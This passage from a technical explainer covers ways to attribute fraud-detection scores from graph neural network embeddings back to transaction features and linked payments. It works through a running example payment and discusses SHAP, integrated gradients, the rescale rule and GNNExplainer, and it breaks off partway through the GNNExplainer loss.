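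In one of their measures, Schumacher and colleagues rotated the embeddings from two runs to match as closely as possible, then compared them. After rotation, node2vec's runs were very similar, and almost identical at large embedding lengths, so they had learned much the same arrangement of nodes in different coordinates. GraphSAGE was less consistent. Rotation doesn't affect which nodes are closest to each other, yet the overlap in nearest neighbors between GraphSAGE runs stayed fairly low at every length. Its dimensions can therefore change between runs in ways that no realignment fully undoes. The graphs were citation, social and similar networks, so the size of the effect on payment data is unknown.

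Accuracy barely varied between runs of the same length, so a bank that monitors only its detection rate would not notice the change.

A classifier that still expects the old dimensions can fail when it receives new embeddings. In *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings*, Hu, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained GraphSAGE to recommend products from Amazon reviews and used its embeddings in five other prediction tasks, such as whether a customer would buy again soon. The models for these tasks had an average AUC between 0.66 and 0.73, depending on the product category, when they used the embeddings they were trained on. When Hu and colleagues gave the same models embeddings from newer GraphSAGE versions trained on more data, the AUC fell to about 0.5, the score of random guessing.

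They train each new version together with a matrix that converts its embeddings back to the previous version's coordinates. The old models then lost less than 1% of their AUC, while recommendation quality fell by about 3%. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes the same kind of conversion in a job-matching service, where live tests found no loss in the service's metrics. A fraud team could use this to keep dimension 17 roughly comparable between versions, so that old case files stay consistent with new ones, but the dimension still wouldn't have a name.

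### One signal spread over many dimensions

SHAP also makes an embedding look less important than it is, because it divides the credit for one signal among all the columns that contain it. Suppose two columns hold identical values and the model needs only one of them. Whichever copy SHAP adds second changes nothing, and each copy comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half of the credit, as *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) shows. If 64 dimensions shared a contribution of 3.0 equally, each would get 0.047, and a named column that added only 0.1 would rank above all of them in the analyst's list.

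Real dimensions are not exact copies, and trees do not always divide their splits evenly among similar ones. They may use one dimension for most of their splits, so that it gets most of the credit until the next refit favours another. Leaving out one dimension at a time and retraining doesn't solve the problem. *Feature Importance* (2023) points out that this measure gives a value of zero to any feature that another duplicates perfectly, since the model loses nothing without it. Every dimension could therefore look dispensable even if removing all 64 would make the model much worse.

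The named columns lose credit in the same way. An embedding usually encodes the payment's own amount, so credit for the amount can be split between the amount column and the embedding. In the £900 camera example, the amount contributed 1.7 to the log-odds. Once the table includes an embedding, part of that 1.7 may move to nameless columns, and the analyst would see a smaller figure for the amount even though the model relies on it as much as before.

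*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* reports SHAP values for Sharma's model, which had 79 columns, 64 of them node2vec dimensions. Sharma averaged each column's absolute SHAP value over 2,000 randomly chosen test transfers. The number of distinct senders to the receiving account ranked ninth, with an average of 0.40. The highest average for any node2vec dimension was 0.013, about a thirtieth as much. An analyst reading down the list would dismiss the embeddings.

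But 64 dimensions at up to 0.013 each could add up to 0.83, twice the figure for the sender count. Such a total is only a ceiling. Most dimensions must be below the largest one, and positive and negative contributions within a single transfer offset each other. The ceiling is probably also too high for this dataset. Half of the 64 columns describe the sending account, and most senders in PaySim appear only once, for which Sharma filled the embedding with zeros. If those 32 columns contribute almost nothing, the ceiling drops to about 0.42, close to the sender count. The single values therefore leave open whether the embeddings as a group mattered a great deal or hardly at all. (Adding all the graph columns did not improve detection on the full test set, which suggests that they mattered little there.)

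A better figure sums the contributions of all the embedding dimensions for each payment before taking the absolute value and averaging across payments. For payment T, the total is 3.7 − 0.7 = 3.0 in the original dimensions and 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 in the re-mixed ones. Unlike the separate values, the total does not depend on the choice of coordinates when the classifier is a weighted sum. A report that reads "links to other payments: +3.0" is therefore much more defensible than one that lists the dimensions, although it gives no detail that an analyst could act on. The label is also not fully accurate, because the embedding includes the payment's own features as well.

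### Inputs that were already opaque

Some columns would be hard to explain even without a graph. In the IEEE-CIS data, Vesta never disclosed the exact meaning of most columns, and the publishers of the ULB data replaced nearly all of theirs with mixtures of the original columns. An issuing bank has a similar problem with the risk score it gets from a card network. SHAP may show that this score added 1.5 to the log-odds, but the bank doesn't know which payments or merchants produced it.

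Other inputs are scores that the bank computes itself. Capital One condensed each merchant's embedding into a single column, and eBay's BRIGHT feeds its network the outputs of 512 trees. Sharma added a column from an autoencoder, a small network that compresses each transfer's ten ordinary columns into four numbers and then tries to reconstruct the ten. Sharma trained it only on legitimate transfers, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a transfer is unlike them.

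That column was one of the two largest contributors in a case Sharma describes. Someone withdrew 411,566.70 through an account that had an opening balance of zero and had received money from nine senders. The model gave the withdrawal a fraud probability of 0.677, and it was fraud. An investigator can look up the opening balance, which was the other main contributor, but she can learn from the rebuilding error only that the transfer was unusual in some respect.

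A bank can break down a score of this kind because it has the model. The reconstruction error is the average of ten squared errors, one per column, so Sharma could have reported which column had the largest error. The bank cannot break down a vendor's score or an anonymous column, and neither can methods that trace a score back through the network to its original inputs.

### A perfect stability score for nameless dimensions

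Uddin and Aziz ran into most of these problems in the April 2026 version of their study. They trained GraphSAGE on the IEEE-CIS payments to compress 431 features into a 64-dimensional embedding, which a small neural network turned into a fraud probability. The GNN's test AUC was 0.925, compared with 0.870 for XGBoost. They then froze the embeddings and ran SHAP on the small network alone, using a version that treats the model as a black box and estimates each input's contribution from sampled combinations of inputs. The resulting explanations covered the 64 embedding dimensions, while XGBoost's covered the original features.

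They graded the explanations for faithfulness and stability. For faithfulness, let f(x) be the model's output for payment x, and take the k inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Two common measures compare f(x) with the output after blanking out part of the input:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without its top k inputs)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only its top k inputs)

If the explanation has found the inputs that matter, removing them should change the output a lot and keeping only them should change it little, so comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, in this form, close to zero. In the April version, Uddin and Aziz instead reported sufficiency as the part of the model's performance or output that remains with only the top k inputs, so higher was better.

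Both measures depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates, so they can rate explanations of the same model differently even when its predictions are identical. For payment T, with k = 1 and the output in log-odds, removing the top original dimension changes the output by 3.7, and keeping only that dimension overshoots the true score by 0.7. In the re-mixed dimensions, removing the top one changes the output by 3.0, and keeping only that one reproduces the score exactly.

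For stability, Uddin and Aziz used Kendall's W, which measures the agreement between several rankings of the same items. If m rankings cover n items, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks of item i, then

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / ( m² (n³ − n) )

where R̄ is the average of the sums. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the sums are all equal, so that the rankings show no common order. Suppose three rankings of the amount, the address and the time of a payment agree that time comes last, and two of them put the amount first while the third puts the address first. The rank sums are 4, 5 and 9, and W is 12 × 14 / (9 × 24) = 0.78.

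The rankings in the study came from 30 random samples of 200 test payments each. W was 0.991 for XGBoost and a perfect 1.000 for the GNN, and Uddin and Aziz rated both as suitable for regulatory documentation. The faithfulness figures looked much worse for the GNN:

| April version | Top 5 inputs | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN, sufficiency (probability) | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| GNN, comprehensiveness (probability) | 0.061 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
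| XGBoost, sufficiency (AUC) | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.511 |
| XGBoost, comprehensiveness (AUC) | 0.193 | 0.260 | 0.288 |

The first column's scores, 0.059 for the GNN and 0.500 for XGBoost, can't be compared directly. The GNN's score is a change in fraud probability, while XGBoost's is based on AUC, where 0.5 is the result of random guessing. Uddin and Aziz described a sufficiency of 0.495 for another of their models as near chance, and by that standard XGBoost's 0.500 is also chance. The five inputs are also 8% of the GNN's 64 dimensions but only about 1% of XGBoost's 431 features, and a bank can look up the features but not the dimensions.

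Uddin and Aziz warn against a direct comparison and attribute the GNN's low scores to embeddings spreading information over many dimensions. That is plausible, since credit is diluted across those dimensions. But a SHAP ranking that missed the important dimensions would also produce low scores, and the figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The perfect W is weaker evidence than it looks. All 30 rankings describe one trained network with frozen embeddings, and only the choice of payments varies. The importance of a dimension depends largely on the network's weights, which stay the same from sample to sample. In the re-mixed version of the example, the sum has a weight of zero, so it ranks last for any set of payments and W is exactly 1. An auditor who read that result would learn that the ranking is reliable and nothing about why the model flags a payment. (Exactly 1.000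 is surprising in itself. Among 64 dimensions, one would expect a few of similar importance to swap places in samples of only 200 payments.)

To give the dimensions some meaning, Uddin and Aziz computed each one's correlation with the original features, a mapping they acknowledge is indirect. It can mislead, as in the worked example, where dimension 1 gets the largest attribution and rises with the amount. The mapping would suggest that T was flagged for large amounts, even though the amount cancels out of its score.

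In December 2026, Uddin published a heavily revised version under a new title, with most of the April figures changed. The GNN now has an AUC of 0.832 and XGBoost has 0.891, on payments made after those in the training set. XGBoost also leads in average precision, 0.503 to 0.376. Uddin reran the April design with both models on the original test payments, and XGBoost again scored higher, 0.854 to 0.654. On this dataset, a bank that chose the less explainable GNN would not have detected more fraud.

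The revision no longer attributes predictions to embedding dimensions. Uddin explains all four models using the same 445 columns and the same 2,000 payments, with the output in log-odds. Faithfulness now uses the two formulas above, with values from randomly chosen training payments in place of blanks, and Uddin divides the results by the total effect to make the models comparable. Uddin tests stability in four ways, by retraining each model from three different random starts, resampling the payments as before, running the neural networks' explanation method twice, and adding slight noise to the inputs. The neural networks' explanations hardly changed in the last two tests, but the noise replaced about two of XGBoost's top ten columns. The table gives the results for retraining and resampling, and the LSTM in it is a neural network that reads a card's payments in order.

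| December version | W, three retrainings | W, resampled payments | Effect lost without the top 10 columns (frauds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.951 | 0.986 | 38% |
| XGBoost | 0.907 | 0.936 | 56% |
| Transformer | 0.858 | 0.947 | 40% |
| GNN | 0.826 | 0.953 | 36% |

The GNN still does better under resampling, where it ranks second of the four models, than under retraining, where it ranks last. Retraining is the more relevant test for a bank, which replaces its models regularly and whose analysts must work with whichever one is running. The top ten columns account for about a third of the GNN's effect on fraud cases, compared with just over half for XGBoost. These are descriptive comparisons on one dataset with three training runs, and the attribution method differs between XGBoost and the neural networks, so small gaps mean little. In April, Uddin and Aziz got a W of only 0.496 for the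 LSTM using a different explanation method and stability test, which shows how much such figures depend on the procedure.

The new figures for the GNN cover only part of its score. Uddin kept the messages from neighbouring payments fixed and divided the credit among the payment's own columns, so the analysis does not explain what the links contributed. Against a reference of zeros, the same procedure would give payment T's own amount and address a contribution of zero, and the whole +3.0 would remain in the fixed messages from A and B.

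## Tracing a score back to the original transaction features

An analyst who asks why payment T received a fraud probability of 0.73 needs an answer about amounts and addresses, both T's own and those of earlier orders from the same device. The bank holds this data and can repeat every calculation that led from it to the score, so it can trace the score back to the data. Comparing the embedding with the original columns is the quickest method, but it can point to the wrong feature. Methods that follow the network's arithmetic are more reliable, but they take more computing time and need a careful choice of what to compare the payment with.

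### Correlating dimensions with features

Uddin and Aziz correlated dimensions with features, and the worked example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose amounts have a variance of 1, address flags equal 1 half the time, every payment has two neighbours, and all these values are independent. Dimension 1 then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.25, and its correlation with the payment's own amount is 1/√2.25 = 0.67. The other correlations are calculated the same way.

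| Feature | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own amount | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Own new-address flag | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0.69 |
| Neighbours' average amount | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Neighbours' share of new addresses | 0.47 | −0.26 | 0.73 |

Both dimensions correlate most with the payment's own amount, which has no effect on the score.

Correlating the features with the log-odds, as in the last column, finds the right ones only because the example makes all features independent. If large orders went to new addresses more often, so that amount and flag had a correlation of 0.5, the amount would have a correlation of 0.34 with a score that doesn't use it. Correlations also describe the whole population, so they cannot explain why T scored high. They can give a data scientist a first guess at what a dimension contains, but they don't belong in a case file.

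### The whole embedding as one group

Another option is to credit the embedding as a whole. *groupShapley* (2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of features, adding or removing each group as a whole. A table with 64 embedding dimensions and nine named columns has 2⁷³ subsets. If the bank sorts the named columns into three groups and makes the embedding a fourth, it has only 16 subsets and can compute every one.

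Grouping the embedding's columns can give a different answer from computing 64 separate values and adding them up. Suppose the trees add 3.0 to the log-odds only when the amount is large and two embedding dimensions are both high. With separate columns, the amount and the two dimensions get 1.0 each, so the embedding's total is 2.0. With grouping, the embedding and the amount get 1.5 each. If the rule needed ten dimensions, the amount would get 0.27 with separate columns and still get 1.5 with grouping. Grouping keeps the amount's credit from shrinking just because the embedding has many columns.

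For payment T, the embedding's +3.0 includes any effect of T's own features. The bank can separate that effect from the effect of the device's history by forming the groups before the network instead of after it. One group holds T's own amount and flag, the other holds the amounts and flags of the earlier orders on the device, and the bank recomputes the embedding for each subset of the groups. With a reference of zeros, the log-odds are −2 with neither group, −2 with T's own features alone, 1.0 with the device's history alone and 1.0 with both. The device's history gets +3.0 and T's own features get 0, which is an explanation an analyst can use. Every subset needs a new run of the network, so ten groups and 100 reference payments would need 102,400 runs per explanation.

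*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (Hieu, 2023) traces scores to individual features, using simulated payments from J.P. Morgan, 2.1% of them fraudulent. The model is adapted from eBay's xFraud, and each payment has three features: the amount, the change in amount since the previous payment, and the time since that payment. To estimate a feature's Shapley value, the program draws another node at random from the payment's neighbourhood, mixes the two nodes' features in a random order, and records how the score changes when that feature switches from one node's value to the other's. It averages the changes over many repetitions.

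The method gives values for named features, but it has two weaknesses. It assigns values only to the payment's own features, so for T it would leave out A's and B's addresses. It also compares a payment with its neighbours, which for a fraud are often frauds too. For example, compared with A or B, T's known address would lower its log-odds by 2.

Even named features are easy to misread. In two fraud cases, the time since the previous payment had a negative Shapley value, which Hieu took to mean that shorter gaps make fraud more likely. But a Shapley value measures how the payment's own gap affected the score, so a negative value means that the gap lowered the score. This may be because the gap was compared with those of neighbouring payments, which can be even shorter in a burst of fraud.

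### Gradients through the network

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. Neural network software already computes gradients for training, so it can compute them for all inputs in a single backward pass. For T, the gradient of the log-odds is 2 for its own new-address flag, 1.5 for each neighbour's flag and 0 for all three amounts. The zeros for the amounts are correct, but the largest gradient belongs to T's own flag, which is 0 and did not raise the score. That gradient describes what would happen if the address were new, so a contribution must also account for how far the input is from a reference.

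Multiplying the gradient by that distance is still not enough, because scores can level off. Suppose each earlier fraud on a device adds 1 to the log-odds, up to a maximum of 3. If the device has 40 frauds, one more or one fewer changes nothing and the gradient is 0, although the frauds are the reason for the high score. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference x′ to the payment x:

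IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first three of the 40 frauds and 0 after that. The average gradient is 3/40, and multiplying it by 40 gives the correct contribution of 3. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. The contributions sum to the difference between the payment's score and the reference's score.

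Integrated gradients also solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates. As *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes, two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. The original and re-mixed versions of T's network give the same outputs, so amounts and flags get the same contributions in both.

The result can vary from payment to payment, as it should. The earlier order was half a standard deviation below the average amount, went to a new address and had no neighbours. Without ReLU, the new address contributes +2 and the amount 0. With ReLU, the network sets the negative second dimension to zero, so the amount's contributions through the two dimensions no longer cancel. The address contributes +1 and the amount −0.5, which raises the log-odds from −2 to −1.5.

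*XG-NID* (2024) applies integrated gradients to a graph with several node types, in a system that detects attacks on computer networks. The method needed no change to the graph network, so a bank could add it to a deployed model. It does not work if boosted trees produce the final score, because a tree's output is flat between splits and every transaction feature would get a contribution of zero.

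### What to compare the payment with

Every contribution so far depends on the reference. The table gives T's full explanation for two references, one with all features at zero and one with the address flags at 0.5, their average in the example.

| | All zeros | Flags at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the reference | −2 | 0.5 |
| T's own new-address flag | 0 | −1 |
| A's new-address flag | +1.5 | +0.75 |
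| B's new-address flag | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| All three amounts | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds of T | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first column compares T with an order of average size to a known address, on a device whose earlier orders were equally ordinary. The second compares it with the average of all payments. T's known address counts in its favour only in the second column, where the device's history also looks half as important. Both columns are correct, so an analyst who writes "the device's history added 3.0" in a case file also has to state which comparison was used.

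*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that an input of zero can never get credit when the reference is all zeros. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows the same bias in photographs of dark objects, such as a black horse. With a black image as the reference, the black pixels that made up the object got almost no credit, but with 1,000 random training images as references, they got a large share. In fraud detection, zeros often stand for reassuring facts, such as a known address or no earlier chargebacks, so a reference of zeros hides evidence in the customer's favour.

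Using the average as the reference has a different defect, because it can describe an impossible payment, such as one whose address is half new. This makes no difference in a weighted sum, but a tree or a neural network may produce strange scores for such a payment. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the contributions against many real reference samples, one at a time, and average the results. They show that this is the correct way to obtain Shapley values for a non-linear model.

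The choice of comparison samples changes what the explanation means. In one example, a model predicted a 74-year-old man's risk of death. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex received most of the weight. When he was compared with other older men, sex had no effect, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison group by clustering on a few meaningful features. A bank could use the merchant's line of business.

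*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a reference with a score near zero and no signal in it. The average in T's example doesn't meet this recommendation, since its log-odds of 0.5 correspond to a fraud probability of 0.62. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) describes a more drastic remedy, training the model to be neutral about the reference. In each batch of 99 training examples, 66 were copies of an empty molecule, half with each label, so that the model learned to score it 0.5. A fraud team would have to train the model to score the reference at the overall fraud rate instead, and would be changing a working model to improve its explanations.

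According to *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), a vector of zeros can be a poor reference for a graph network because it changes how many links the nodes appear to have. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues against the straight-line path, since nothing in a graph lies halfway between two nodes. Its method instead follows the shortest paths through the graph and uses the node furthest from the one being explained as the reference. Payment graphs often contain stars, such as a warehouse address linked to thousands of orders. Every outer node of a star is equally far from the centre, so the method would have thousands of equally valid references for the warehouse.

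### Passing credit back through a chain of models

A two-stage pipeline needs a method that works for both networks and trees. Chen and colleagues' answer, the generalised rescale rule, explains each model separately and then joins the explanations. It starts with the payment, one reference and their two embeddings. The tree explainer divides the difference in score among the embedding dimensions, as in any two-stage pipeline. Another explainer divides the difference in each dimension among the original inputs. The rule then converts the second set of shares into units of the score:

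contribution of input i = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ × ψⱼ / Δⱼ

Here Δⱼ is the difference between the payment and the reference in dimension j, cᵢⱼ is the part of that difference due to input i, and ψⱼ is dimension j's credit in the final model. For T and a reference of zeros, Δ is (3.7, 0.7) and ψ is (+3.7, −0.7), so the ratios ψⱼ/Δⱼ are 1 and −1.

| Input | Part of dimension 1 | Part of dimension 2 | Contribution to the log-odds |
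|---|---|---|---|
| T's amount | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A's amount | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B's amount | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| T's new-address flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's new-address flag | 1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| B's new-address flag | 1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | 3.7 | 0.7 | +3.0 |

The amounts cancel, as they do in the model. Chen and colleagues prove that the contributions always add up to the difference in score, and that they are exact Shapley values if every model in the chain is linear.

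With trees, the contributions assigned to the input features are approximations. Suppose T's classifier were a single tree that returns +2 if dimension 1 is above 2 and −1 otherwise. Crossing that threshold raises the score by 3.0, all of it due to dimension 1, and the rule divides the 3.0 among the inputs in proportion to each one's part of the 3.7.

| Input | Rescale rule | Exact Shapley value |
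|---|---|---|
| T's amount | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| B's amount | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| A's amount | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A's new-address flag | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| B's new-address flag | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The amounts should now receive credit, because without them dimension 1 would be exactly 2.0 and the tree would return −1. The rule finds the important inputs but gives the small ones the wrong credit. T's and B's amounts are equally able to push dimension 1 over the threshold once two of the larger parts are present, so their exact attribution values are equal.

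Dividing by Δⱼ can also cause trouble when it is small. If the payment is at 2.01 and the reference at 1.99, with a step of 3.0 between them, the ratio is 3.0 / 0.02 = 150. An input that raised the dimension by 1.00 would then get a contribution of +150, and one that lowered it by 0.98 would get −147. Averaging over many references should reduce the effect of such cases, but a bank would be wise to check for them.

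Chen and colleagues tested the rule on several chains. In the one closest to a two-stage pipeline, a neural network extracts features from images of handwritten digits, and boosted trees decide whether the digit is a zero. They erased the 10% of pixels that each method rated most important and measured how much the prediction changed. The rule did better than KernelSHAP and LIME, two common methods that treat the whole chain as a black box, and about as well as a third, IME. It was roughly ten times faster than all three.

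Chen and colleagues also tested the rescale rule on real applications for loans secured on a home. They split the 22 features among three parties to simulate a bank whose boosted trees took in a fraud score from other boosted trees and a credit score from a neural network. TreeSHAP on the bank's model showed only that the two scores mattered a great deal. The rescale rule traced the fraud score mainly to the age of the applicant's oldest credit account, and the credit score mainly to the time since the last missed payment. It was again competitive with the best black-box methods and several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME.

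The three parties would not have to share their models. The bank sends each score provider the credit that its score received, and the provider divides that credit among its own inputs and returns the result. If a card network's score added 1.5 to the log-odds, the issuing bank could learn which features of the card's history account for the 1.5. All parties must use the same reference payments, and the card network has to agree to help. The rule would also suit eBay's BRIGHT, where 512 trees prepare the inputs for a graph network. Credit assigned to a tree's output can be traced through that tree to the columns it tests.

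None of the chains in these tests contained a graph network. Averaging over neighbours is a linear step, so GraphSAGE should fit the rule well. An attention layer, however, multiplies each neighbour's features by a weight that depends on those features, and the tests don't cover that. Unlike integrated gradients, the rule can also give different attributions for two networks that always give the same output. Chen and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for debugging and finding leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest exact methods or models that people can read directly, where either is feasible.

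The chain starts from Shapley values for the trees, which depend on how the explainer handles missing information. When a tree splits on an absent feature, TreeSHAP averages over both branches, including any the payment never took. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) proposes stopping at that split and returning the value of the last node reached. A feature that no tree tested for this payment then gets exactly zero, whereas TreeSHAP may give it credit. On a model of ten-year mortality, TreeSHAP's values for age were about 50% larger for some patients, and the two methods sometimes disagreed about the most important feature. In a two-stage pipeline, any credit TreeSHAP gives to an untested embedding dimension would be traced back to the neighbours' amounts and addresses.

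### Explainers trained on the embedding

Companies often use the same embeddings for several purposes, such as spotting fraudulent buyers and fake reviews. In *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) train one explainer, TAGE, for the embedding and combine it with a simple gradient calculation for each later model. The gradient shows which embedding dimensions matter for the prediction. The explainer, a small neural network, takes that list, scores every link near the node and keeps the links that best preserve those dimensions. It trains without labels, on random lists in which only a few dimensions are important.

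Xie and colleagues tested TAGE on data from an online shop, a graph of 5.86 million buyers, sellers, products and reviews with 63 million links. They removed the links that the explainer rated highest and measured the fall in the predicted probability. For fraudulent buyers, the fall was 0.27 with TAGE and 0.20 with PGExplainer, an established method that needs separate training for each task. For sellers it was 0.65 compared with 0.32, and for reviews 0.57 compared with 0.23. The results varied widely between nodes, with standard deviations of up to 0.42. PGExplainer did better on sellers after training on buyers (0.55) than after training on sellers, which suggests that its training on sellers had gone badly.

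The time savings are clearer. On a protein dataset with 121 prediction tasks, Xie and colleagues estimate that TAGE would take 0.83 days and PGExplainer 10.7 days. For a single task, TAGE took 33 minutes and PGExplainer about two hours.

TAGE returns links instead of features, so a fraud analyst would learn that A and B mattered but not that their addresses did. It also discards negative gradients. T's gradient is positive for dimension 1 and negative for dimension 2, so the explainer would concentrate on dimension 1. A supplies 2.0 of that dimension and B supplies 1.5, which would make A look more important even though each raises the log-odds by 1.5.

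*TACENR* (Papanikou and Pitoura, 2026) aims to explain a node's embedding in terms of named features. The method finds the nodes whose embeddings are most and least similar to the one in question, then fits a linear regression to predict the similarity from three kinds of feature: the nodes' own data, graph statistics such as the number of links, and closeness in the graph. The regression weights show which features place the node near some nodes and far from others. Rotating the embedding space leaves the similarities unchanged, so the basic version does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The version that Papanikou and Pitoura prefer does depend on it, because it gives each dimension its own weight.

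In tests on citation and protein networks, graph statistics were often among the most influential features, even where the nodes had hundreds of feature columns. When Papanikou and Pitoura added columns of random noise, the method rarely selected them. However, its regression describes where T's embedding lies, and it takes the fraud score into account only if the dimension weights come from the classifier. The method must also compare T with every node in the graph to find similar ones. For BRIGHT's 56.7 million nodes and embeddings of length 512, that is about 29 billion multiplications per explanation, so a bank would have to search a sample.

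### Embeddings with readable dimensions

If each dimension had a meaning, SHAP on the embedding would be enough. Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024), in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, try to train such embeddings. They multiply each dimension of a node's embedding by each of seven graph measures, such as the node's number of links, and put the products in a table. Two extra training penalties push the table towards a few large entries and towards different measures for different dimensions. The new embeddings predicted links almost as well as the originals, within 2% on average.

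The tables contain less information about a single payment than they seem to. Every row is the same list of seven measures multiplied by one embedding value, so the measures rank in the same order, or exactly the reverse, for every dimension. Shafi and colleagues also ignore any data attached to the nodes, so no dimension could come to represent "large amounts".

Other models are designed so that each embedding dimension has a meaning. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) describes two methods, RaDE and GRaCE, in which each dimension measures similarity to a particular prototype node. In a payment graph, a prototype could be a closed fraud case, and an analyst who saw that dimension 17 raised the score could open that case's file. *Aitchison Embeddings for Learning Compositional Graph Representations* (Nakis, Kosma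 and colleagues, 2026) represents each node as a mixture of a few typical roles, so a merchant might be 80% one role and 20% another. These embeddings performed about as well as strong conventional ones at classifying nodes and predicting links, but someone still has to interpret and name the roles.

A bank that wants to keep its present network can convert the embeddings into a more interpretable form after training, as Piaggesi and colleagues did in *DINE*. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses a different method, a sparse autoencoder, on GraphCast, a graph network that forecasts the weather. The autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few patterns from a much larger learned dictionary. Researchers can plot a pattern on a world map to see what it represents. Payment patterns can't be mapped this way, so an analyst would have to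 read through the payments in which a pattern is strongest and guess what they have in common.

None of this work tested readable embeddings on card payments, and the link-prediction tests do not show how much detection performance a bank would give up by using them. For now, tracing the score through the network is the safer choice because it leaves the detection model unchanged.

### From thousands of contributions to one sentence

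T has only six pairs of payment and feature, but a two-layer GraphSAGE on the IEEE-CIS columns has nearly 119,000, too many for an analyst to read. Because the contributions are all in log-odds, the bank can add them up in whatever way suits the reader, such as by feature across all neighbours or by the identifier that links the neighbours to the payment. For T, with the reference of zeros, the result might read: "Two earlier orders from this device went to new addresses, which multiplied the odds of fraud by about 20. The size of the order made no difference."

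Summing the contributions of a device's past payments can hide mixed evidence. Suppose payment C, to a known address, also came from T's device, so that T's log-odds are 0. With the flags at 0.5 in the reference, A and B contribute +0.5 each and C contributes −0.5. The device's total is +0.5, so it is better to report the positive and negative parts separately. With a reference of zeros, A and B contribute +1.0 each and C contributes nothing, although removing C would raise T's log-odds by 1.0. C dilutes the evidence from A and B, and methods that remove whole links can show this effect, while feature attributions cannot.

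Neighbours that belong to two groups can also be counted twice. Suppose A shares both a device and an email address with T, while B shares only the device. The device group adds up to 3.0 and the email group to 1.5, a total of 4.5 for an effect of 3.0. Chen and colleagues propose scaling the group scores down to match the true total, which gives 2.0 and 1.0 here, and adding a group for everything left over. They used this rule for sets of genes, which overlap in the same way.

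Integrated gradients is practical only for payments that someone will examine. It needs the neighbours' original features, which fast systems don't fetch at the checkout. The bank has to fetch them only once per explanation, but the rest of the scoring is repeated at every step, and it took the full network 68 milliseconds per payment in Lu and colleagues' test at eBay. Fifty steps would take 3.4 seconds, plus the time for the gradients. That is too slow while a customer waits, but a bank that flags 1,000 payments out of a million could explain all the flagged ones in an hour or two on one machine.

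Some inputs, such as V258 in the IEEE-CIS data, have no public names, so a score can be traced to them but no further. A bank can sometimes leave such inputs out of its model. Hieu removed two columns of abstract codes from the J.P. Morgan data, partly because they would not help explain anything, and average precision rose from 0.877 to 0.921. That data is simulated, so real codes may be harder to do without.

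Named neighbour features need no tracing. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* applied TreeSHAP directly to the graph columns. The receiving account's total number of transfers ranked eleventh, two places below its number of distinct senders. The sender's own count and both columns marking repeat accounts scored exactly zero, as expected when few senders appear twice. For T, two columns, the device's number of earlier orders and the share of those orders that went to new addresses, would have given the analyst nearly the whole explanation in the time it takes to run TreeSHAP.

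## Explaining a score by the accounts and links behind it

An investigator who suspects a fraud ring needs to know which linked payments raised the score, as well as which features did, so she can decide which other cards to block and whose accounts to examine. Several methods identify these payments by weakening or removing links in the graph and measuring how the score changes. Their results can differ because some methods adjust all the links together, some remove one at a time, and some try many combinations.

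Payment T shows the differences. Suppose its device has three earlier orders. A and B were large and went to new addresses, while C was slightly below average in size and went to a known address. T's log-odds are then 0, a fraud probability of 0.50, and the bank flags the payment. The amounts still cancel out, so the score depends only on the addresses:

log-odds = 2 × own address flag + 3 × neighbours' share of new addresses − 2

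### GNNExplainer step by step

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed the best-known of these methods. It starts by collecting every node and link whose messages reach the payment, since nothing else can affect the score. For the two-layer GraphSAGE with sampled neighbours described earlier, that is up to 276 payments and 275 links. The aim is to find a small part of this graph, G_S, and a few features, X_S, that preserve as much information as possible about the prediction Y:

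maximise MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

MI stands for mutual information and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed because the network is already trained, so the task is to find a small subgraph that makes the network's prediction as certain as possible.

There are far too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer therefore gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, and multiplies the link's message by it. Gradient descent adjusts the masks, while the network's own matrices stay fixed. In the version that Ying and colleagues actually optimise, the loss is

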